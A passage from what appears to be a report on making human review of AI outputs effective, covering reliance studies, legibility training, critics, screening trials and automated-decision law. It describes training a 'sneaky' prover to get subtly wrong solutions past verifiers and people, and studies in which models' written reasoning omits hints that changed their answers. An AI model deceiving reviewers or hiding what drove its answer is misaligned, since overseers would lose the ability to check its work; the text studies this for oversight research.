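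A more durable finding is that a model's accuracy barely predicted how useful its rationales were. The most accurate model also produced the largest share of rationales that were not useful. All three models were weak by present standards, answering only 56% to 67% of the questions correctly, and newer models would surely produce fewer false statements. But a buyer still can't infer from a model's test scores that its explanations will help a reviewer.

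### Explanations that help until they are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, scored right and wrong AI answers separately. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Sixteen workers had no help. The other groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages, both, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim. The single explanations included ChatGPT's verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

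| What workers saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, workers were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% without help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers with the explanation caught only 35% of the errors, fewer than they would have caught by guessing. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones.

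Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over either one alone, although it took 2.7 minutes per claim. This suggests that a link to the evidence may not protect reviewers from a bad summary of it, but with only 16 workers in each group, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

For workers who had only the explanation, the most common cue for rejecting a wrong one was that it contradicted itself. Those who also had the passages relied mostly on the passages. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in New York City. A reader could catch this error without knowing anything about Hughes. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so reviewers may lose this cue, and the remaining errors may be harder to see.

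The experiment had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the workers may have followed wrong verdicts because of the reasons or simply because the verdicts came from an AI. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of an invented AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

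Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. By the standard of the contract test, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to agree. People could not have told this from their own impressions, because each feature raised their confidence and their opinion of how well Theta had justified its answer.

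Some explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions for users. The idea is promising, but the result comes from only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. Software that highlights contradictions would also miss explanations that are consistent but wrong.

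In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), explanations had a drawback and no measurable benefit. Clinicians chose antidepressants based on descriptions of patients. When the AI's recommendation was right, no type of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. When it was wrong and came with a list of the features it was based on, they chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% when they had no recommendation.

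### Confidence is a poor substitute for the test

*Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning* (Ong, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows why a company could be misled if it just asked reviewers whether the reasons help, instead of testing it. Ten eye specialists, ten trainees and ten senior medical students worked on 30 difficult published cases, with and without the chance to discuss them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 60% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 70%, and six of the 30 participants did worse with it than without it.

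*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) reports that participants felt more confident and found the work less demanding when they used the AI, whether or not it helped them. Confidence rose even when a participant had been right alone and became wrong after talking to the AI. It rose without justification in about a third of all cases. A participant in that position would have said in a survey that the AI had helped.

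The participant accepted a correct insight from the AI in 93% of the successful conversations and an incorrect one in 59% of the failed ones. These clinicians could freely question the AI's reasoning, but the discussion brought no significant gain on the hardest cases, which fewer than 30% of people solved alone. The study compared talking with the AI to working without it, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its answers.

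### Training a model to write reasons that people can check

Developers usually train a model to get the right answer, or to write text that people like, and neither goal requires the model's reasons to expose a mistake. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a weaker model, the *verifier*, could check. They then tested whether people could check them too. The verifier's initial training used roughly a thousandth of the computing power of the prover's, and the verifier stood in for a person who knows less than the AI.

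The training used school arithmetic problems with known answers and repeated the following steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns from the known answers to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
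4. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, go into the verifier's training material, and the next round starts from the original models.

The reward compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. If *V′* is the amount by which the score exceeds that average, the reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
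- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A helpful prover is penalized most when it makes a wrong solution look very convincing. The sneaky prover gives the verifier increasingly convincing wrong solutions. A trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next, once the verifier has learned from it, and the sneaky prover needs more and more training to find another.

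Kirchner and colleagues wanted the final prover and verifier to have two properties, which real models reach only approximately. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same type can get a wrong solution past the verifier. For a human reviewer, completeness corresponds to few false alarms and soundness to a high catch rate.

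The size gap between the prover and the verifier matters. With a verifier another ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

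They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, not for being right. The prover learned to convince the verifier, but its own accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Developers who train a model on whether people find its explanations convincing run a similar risk if those people can't reliably spot errors.

### What people could check after the training

In the main human test in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left almost 16,000 judgments. As a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer, solved the problem in several ways at once and eventually made little sense to a reader. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those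 from less heavily trained models.

People judged solutions more accurately and faster over successive rounds of prover-verifier training. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they judged those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems. Persuasion alone is unlikely to explain this improvement, because the researchers gave each person equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting more of everything would not have made anyone more accurate.

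The sneaky solutions changed in the opposite direction. Early ones contained obvious nonsense, while later ones had a single small flaw in otherwise sound reasoning, and people caught fewer of them. This result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have distorted it. But it shows that the same training also produces a model skilled at deception, which a company would have to keep away from its users.

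The model gained only half as much accuracy from legibility training as it did from training on right answers alone. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports scores of about 60% for the model trained for legibility and 80% for the one trained only on right answers. A reviewer may still prefer the less accurate model because its wrong solutions are easy to reject, but only if somebody has time to redo the rejected work.

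Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by splitting the job between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The *solver* is trained only to get the right answer. The *translator* rewrites the solver's working in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. The verifier and a sneaky translator have the same roles as before. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method scored 22.3%, though they acknowledge that it may have scored lower because it had no room to work out the answer before writing it up.

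They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test the translations on people. The solutions became shorter and more structured, which may or may not make errors easier to find. Nobody has shown that this training transfers to work without clear answers. Kirchner and colleagues studied only school arithmetic. The training needs thousands of cases with known answers, though a law firm might collect enough labelled contracts to try it.

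### Using AI to find the faults

An AI can also help a reviewer by criticizing an answer instead of defending it. A *critique* states what is wrong with an output and, ideally, where. Critiques suit the contracts that the AI has cleared for transfer, because a single clause can prove that a contract restricts transfer, while proving that it doesn't requires checking the whole contract. If a second AI objects that clause 31 treats a change of ownership as an assignment, the lawyer can read clause 31 and settle the matter in minutes.

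Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code by having people insert subtle bugs for it to find. It caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer imaginary problems than the model alone. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover could supply the flawed work for training such critics.

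False alarms determine whether a critic saves time. Suppose the AI is wrong about 10 of the 100 supply contracts, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The lawyer receives 17 objections, eight of them justified. Checking all 17 at 4 minutes each takes 68 minutes, and redoing eight contracts at 40 minutes each takes 320, for a total of 388 minutes. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the critic raises about 11 objections, fewer than two of them justified. After a run of false alarms, the lawyer may start dismissing objections without reading the clause, as the breast radiologists did with unexpected marks.

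In both cases, a lawyer who reads only the contracts with objections will miss 20% of the errors, however carefully they read. The critic gives no reasons when it doesn't object, so the company should measure the critic's catch rate and false alarms separately from the lawyer's, using the same known cases.

A critic that has to object to everything can help reviewers catch errors, but it can also turn them against correct answers. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue both for and against every claim, true or false, although it sometimes took the same side twice. Compared with a single explanation, the two arguments raised workers' accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, but cut it from 87% to 73% where the verdict was right. ChatGPT was right often enough that the loss was larger than the gain overall.

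Some of the forced arguments relied on invented facts. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The argument in favour repeated this ranking, and the argument against gave the correct one, which was fifth. Workers who saw only the two arguments could not check which was true, so many chose the side that sounded stronger. A critique that quotes its source gives the reviewer better evidence.

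### Measuring whether stated reasons are the real ones

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer. The usual definition is stricter and requires the stated reasons to be the ones that led the AI to its answer. Their translator could replace the solver's whole argument and still meet their definition.

Researchers can test for faithfulness in the stronger sense by adding something that shouldn't affect an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested option, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from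 early 2025, and newer models may differ. The test covers only influences the researchers planted, so it can't show how often a model leaves out others.

When a lawyer is checking a single output, an omission like this is harmless if the stated reasons settle the question, as a quoted clause can. It matters if the lawyer relies on the AI's judgment for something they don't check.

Suppose the deal team mentions in its request to the AI that it expects the contract to be transferable. If the AI agrees and lists every clause with a note on why it is harmless, the lawyer will probably read only a few of those clauses and trust that the AI examined each one before it reached its answer. If the AI instead adopted the deal team's opinion and wrote the notes to fit, the notes would look the same but be much weaker evidence. Greengrass makes the related point that a clinical AI's explanation is itself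 an output that somebody has to evaluate.

The company can use the contracts it has already collected to test whether the deal team's expectations influence the AI's answers. It runs each contract through the AI twice, once with a neutral request and once with the same request plus a sentence saying that the deal team expects no restriction. If the answer changes to "no restriction" and the AI's reasons don't mention the added sentence, they have left out what changed the answer. A handful of such cases would justify removing the deal team's opinions from requests and reading more of the clauses that the AI calls harmless.

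## Arranging a review when no usable reasons can be had

An AI's reasons may persuade a company's reviewers without helping them judge whether its output is right, or the company may buy a system that gives no reasons. Either way, reviewers have no easy way to check the outputs. The company can still decide which cases they review, how much work they do on each, and whether they see the AI's answer before or after doing that work.

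### Working first and comparing afterwards

In the most thorough arrangement, the reviewer does the whole task before seeing the AI's answer. This takes as long as working without AI, but it gives the company a second judgement, which can catch errors that the first one misses.

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the findings in a set of scans, and an AI also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same finding in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they miss exactly the same findings, the figure stays at 10%. When both have the miss rate *m*, the share that both miss is

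m² + r·m(1 − m)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

This benefit depends on someone following up every finding either of them reports, including false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, up to 10% of healthy scans need a second look.

The same trade-off applies to the supply contracts. Suppose the lawyer reads all 100 and gets five wrong, the AI gets ten wrong, and they make the same error on three. They then disagree about nine contracts. If a second lawyer spends 40 minutes on each of the nine and settles them correctly, this adds 360 minutes to the first lawyer's 4,000 and leaves three errors instead of five. Avoiding those two errors is worth 12,000 minutes if each missed error counts as 6,000, as assumed earlier.

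Breast cancer screening has long used two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that European guidelines recommend double reading, and that a meta-analysis found it detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Programmes typically detect about five cancers per 1,000, so this is a modest gain for twice the reading.

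An AI can replace one of two human readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (confidence interval 0% to 9%). The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading the mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

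### How far people and AI make the same mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, whereas they would both have been wrong on 13% if their errors were independent. On another 12.7%, the people were right and the model was wrong, so people could still have corrected many of the model's errors.

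The overlap was larger in a study of mammograms from 454 women who had developed a second breast cancer. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, report that radiologists missed 211 of the cancers and an AI missed 183. Both missed 145, compared with about 85 expected if their misses were independent. Part of the overlap comes from cancers that did not show on the mammogram at all.

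Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, and the counts from Jung and colleagues imply about 0.54. In the example with two 10% miss rates, both judgements would miss the same finding in between 4.7% and 5.9% of cases. The second judgement would catch roughly half of what the first missed, instead of the nine-tenths it would catch if the errors were uncorrelated. The correlation between the errors of two AI models was 0.60, so a second model would be a less independent check than a person.

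Telling an AI to think differently from people does not reliably stop it from making similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and AI forecasting errors were positively correlated. The correlation stayed positive in nearly every case when the researchers prompted models to argue against the human view or to rely on other information.

Showing people the AI's answer first makes the overlap worse. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% among people without help. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause, but the difference is large. It cannot be seen in overall accuracy, which hardly changed (61.7% against 62.5%).

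In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists acting as second readers could see what the first reader, either a colleague or an AI, had marked. They caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that first readers had missed. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or an AI increased error corrections from 13.6% to 19.1% of cases. All the second readers saw the marks, so the study does not show how many cancers they would have caught by reading independently.

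The reviewer should therefore record an answer before seeing the AI's. The company can decide separately whether to show the AI's answer afterwards. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who double-count the evidence they share with the AI, as the chest X-ray readers did. In this model, when the shared evidence overlaps moderately, seeing a weak AI's answer makes people less accurate, so the company does better to withhold it. A sufficiently capable AI's answer is worth showing despite the double counting.

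### Full work on selected cases

If there are too many cases for reviewers to work through each one independently, they can use an AI's score to choose which ones get more attention. The largest test of this idea is MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading.

In the procedure Lång and colleagues describe, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious places, and radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the images without them. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

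In the first 80,000 women, screening with AI support took 46,345 readings instead of 83,231, a reduction of 44.3%. Over the whole trial, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

Detecting more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*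 describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The trial gives stronger evidence that AI support did not raise the rate by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is strong evidence for using an AI score to decide who gets a second reader, but much weaker evidence for leaving cases unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The women in the AI group also benefited from the risk scores and marks on the radiologist's screen, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from selecting who got a second reader.

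### Errors that the AI is confident about

Selection fails when the AI is confident and wrong, because nobody reviews the case. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows how often this might happen if nobody read the low-scoring examinations. The 70% that the AI scored as least suspicious contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, or 1.8%. Both radiologists had rated their suspicion at 3 or more out of 5 for 12 of the 107, so not all of these cancers were ones a reader would find only by luck. The same 70% contained 34.5% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but two radiologists had also cleared those women.

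Answers that AI models give in words are harder to sort by confidence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human or AI source to decide whose answer to use. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever was better, the people or the model.

The usual remedy is to also review a random sample of the cases that the AI is confident about. Suppose a company reads the 200 least confident of every 1,000 answers and a random 50 of the other 800. If ten of the 800 are wrong, the sample will probably contain one of them or none. If the AI misreads a new form of contract and 160 are wrong, the sample will contain about ten, and the company will know that it can't rely on the AI's confidence. The sample reveals failures that have become common but misses most individual errors. In the Norwegian data,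 radiologists had found cancer in about one in 6,700 of the low-scoring examinations, so even a sample of 1,000 would probably have included none of those cancers.

The company should mix the sampled cases with the selected ones, because reviewers may draw conclusions from how a case reached them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld its prediction on cases where showing it might mislead clinicians. Withholding predictions partly undid the harm from inaccurate ones. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction made more false-negative errors, perhaps because they took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

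Having people review only selected outputs can also work better than having them review everything. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants had help from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which gave only a probability and no reasons.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement without the AI | 68.9% |
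| People judge every statement and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides every statement | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decided alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. Human time fell from about 45 seconds per statement to 20. When people saw a confident probability, they often overruled it wrongly, mainly because they trusted their own impressions too much. On uncertain statements they did better than the AI, and seeing its probability barely helped. The participants were amateurs and their mistakes harmed nobody, so the thresholds do not apply to a hospital or a law firm.

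### Making people deliberate before they accept

Making reviewers think a little before they can accept the AI's answer takes less effort than making them do the full work. Psychologists call ways of doing this *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

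Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well they identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
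| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced deliberation reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people who had never seen the AI's wrong suggestion still did far better. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, so people who were forced to deliberate must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply about 67% accuracy in those cases instead of 72%. Forced deliberation is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

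Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three devices, although a click takes much less time than making an initial decision. People rated the forced designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them a little less on average, but those two differences could be due to chance. Across designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a review screen by asking its staff which they prefer may pick one on which they catch fewer errors.

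When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved accuracy on the full task, including the choice of replacement, among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while other participants' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

Every AI suggestion in this experiment came with an explanation, so the experiment does not directly test outputs without one. When there is no explanation to think about, a reviewer can deliberate only by doing some of the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions as changing the effort involved by making it unavoidable. A 30-second pause may be enough to look at a photograph of a meal, but it doesn't help a lawyer who needs 40 minutes to read a contract.

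Later work suggests that deciding first has a drawback. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer remained far less accurate than the AI. People who have committed to an answer may defend it. Shi and colleagues still propose testing an initial human judgement, particularly for cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

### Splitting the output into parts

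A company can sometimes make a bare output easier to check by asking the AI a series of smaller questions. Suppose the contract tool can only answer "restricted" or "not restricted". The company can run it on each of the 80 pages separately. The lawyer then has 80 bare answers, but can check each one in half a minute by reading the page. If the tool marks three pages, the lawyer reads those first and may find the restriction in under two minutes. Mahoney and colleagues' method of scoring pieces of an email chain worked similarly.

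If the tool wrongly marks 1% of harmless pages, more than half of all contracts will have at least one false mark, but the lawyer can dismiss each one in half a minute. If the tool marks nothing, the lawyer can read a few pages that are likely to contain a restriction and a random selection of the rest, though this is a much weaker check than reading the whole contract. The method also misses restrictions that depend on two pages together. For example, page 3 may define "transfer" to include a change of ownership, and page 40 may forbid any transfer without consent.

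Splitting an output into parts helps only if the reviewer judges the parts independently. Shi and colleagues tested a system in which an AI divided each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others to a person. Overall accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for people without help. But on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% for people without help. On one set of questions, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so participants were mostly reading its answers again in smaller pieces. A company that splits an output should leave some parts blank for the reviewer, including parts that the AI is sure about.

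### Declaring the decision automated

The company can also stop reviewing each case, say openly that the AI decides, and rely on audits and appeals. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a year, and re-deriving each one would take 40 minutes, or about 6,700 hours in all. Auditing a random 400 and re-examining 200 that people appeal would take 400 hours. The audit gives a usable estimate of the error rate, much as a sample does in document review, and the appeals correct some mistakes.

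The argument for full automation is strongest where people add little. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking task, people would still be more accurate than the AI on 13.9% of statements. Their advantage would be so small that involving them would barely improve on full automation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) places even GPT-4o in the range where the AI alone beats a person working with it. In medicine, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* discusses systems that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays without a radiologist's direct involvement. Radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images, so sorting these out automatically could save a lot of work.

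Reviewing everything can also be a poor use of experts' time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades.

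The main objection concerns accountability. Faas and colleagues say that human oversight secures accountability and preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives, and that the European AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. Someone refused parole can reasonably want a person to have considered their case and to answer for the result, and a low error rate in an audit does not give them that, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than a parole board.

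This objection supports review only when the reviewer does more than sign an unread output. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. A reviewer who approves bare outputs in a few seconds each lacks the knowledge to recognise a problem, and blaming that person for an error would let the organisation that designed the arrangement avoid responsibility. Declaring the decision automated at least makes clear that the organisation has to answer for it.

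Another weakness of appeals is that they reveal only errors that somebody notices and has a reason to contest. A student won't appeal an undeserved high grade, and a woman whose cancer the AI missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Where errors that go unappealed do serious harm, the organisation would need frequent audits that measure them separately. If it can't find them soon enough to prevent the harm, it should keep people reviewing individual cases.

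### Matching the arrangement to the work

An organisation can combine these arrangements, for example by automating routine cases and having people work independently on the most serious ones. The table gives a starting point for each.

| Arrangement | Stakes of an error | Volume | Time to do one case by hand | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent work before seeing the AI's answer | High | Low enough to staff | Any | Errors that the person and the AI share |
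| Full work on selected cases, plus a random sample | Moderate; high if a person still looks at every case | High | Minutes to hours | Rare errors that the AI is confident about |
| Forced deliberation | Moderate | Moderate | Seconds to a few minutes | Many wrong answers, and some wrongly rejected right ones |
| Splitting into parts | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Long, with parts that people can judge quickly | Errors that depend on how the parts fit together |
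| Automation with audits and appeals | Low, or easy to reverse | Very high | Any, if people add little accuracy | Individual errors that nobody notices or contests |

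## Finding out whether a review is real or nominal

In most of these arrangements, a person still approves at least some outputs, but their review may be real or nominal. European and British law place fewer restrictions on decisions in which a person takes a real part. The rules cover what a reviewer must be able to do but not how many errors the reviewer must catch, so an organisation that wants to know how many its reviewers catch has to measure it.

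### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It works as a ban on such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. It can cover a refused loan or job application, but it doesn't cover the supply contract decisions, because those are about a company's contracts and not about a person. The penalties can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine for Uber with decisions of this kind.

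Under guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, an organisation can't escape Article 22 just by having somebody click "approve". According to that guidance, *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Similarly, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, requires a person to review the decision before it takes effect and to have discretion to alter it. Neither regulator specifies how often a reviewer must change decisions for their influence to count as "actual", and even a reviewer who changes one decision in 2,000 has had some influence.

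In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it gave her the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA said its clients made the actual decisions, and argued that Article 22 did not apply to it.

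In this judgment, the CJEU looked beyond the formal decision to how often outcomes follow the score, which is useful evidence. But it set no threshold for "draws strongly". High agreement between scores and outcomes also can't show whether a bank employee followed the score or assessed the applicant and reached the same conclusion.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more, because people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

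These duties do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The listed fields include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, which gives the original date as 2 August 2026.

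Awareness is also a weak requirement, because most of the medical students followed wrong alerts despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the providers of AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective. The two-person rule comes closest to giving inspectors something to count, but they would be counting reviewers rather than errors.

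Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new regime took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The regulator, the ICO, issued draft guidance in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as forthcoming in mid-November. The draft's criteria for meaningful involvement, as listed in Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), include the timing of the review, the reviewer's training and power to change the decision, and access to the relevant data.

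Practice seems to fall short of even these descriptions. The ICO (2026) reports in an impact assessment that organisations do not consistently ensure meaningful human involvement. The regulator gathered evidence from 30 employers, many of whom probably make solely automated hiring decisions without all the required safeguards, according to an article published by the legal directory Chambers.

Organisations have a reason to overstate human involvement, since these rules cover only solely automated decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the practice after greenwashing and advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

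### Three institutions and their replies

The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims for treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

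Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software just matched codes and was not AI, that it sped up payment for routine claims, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. That last point doesn't address who pays for the treatment. Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others proceed, but did not decide whether the reviews were adequate.

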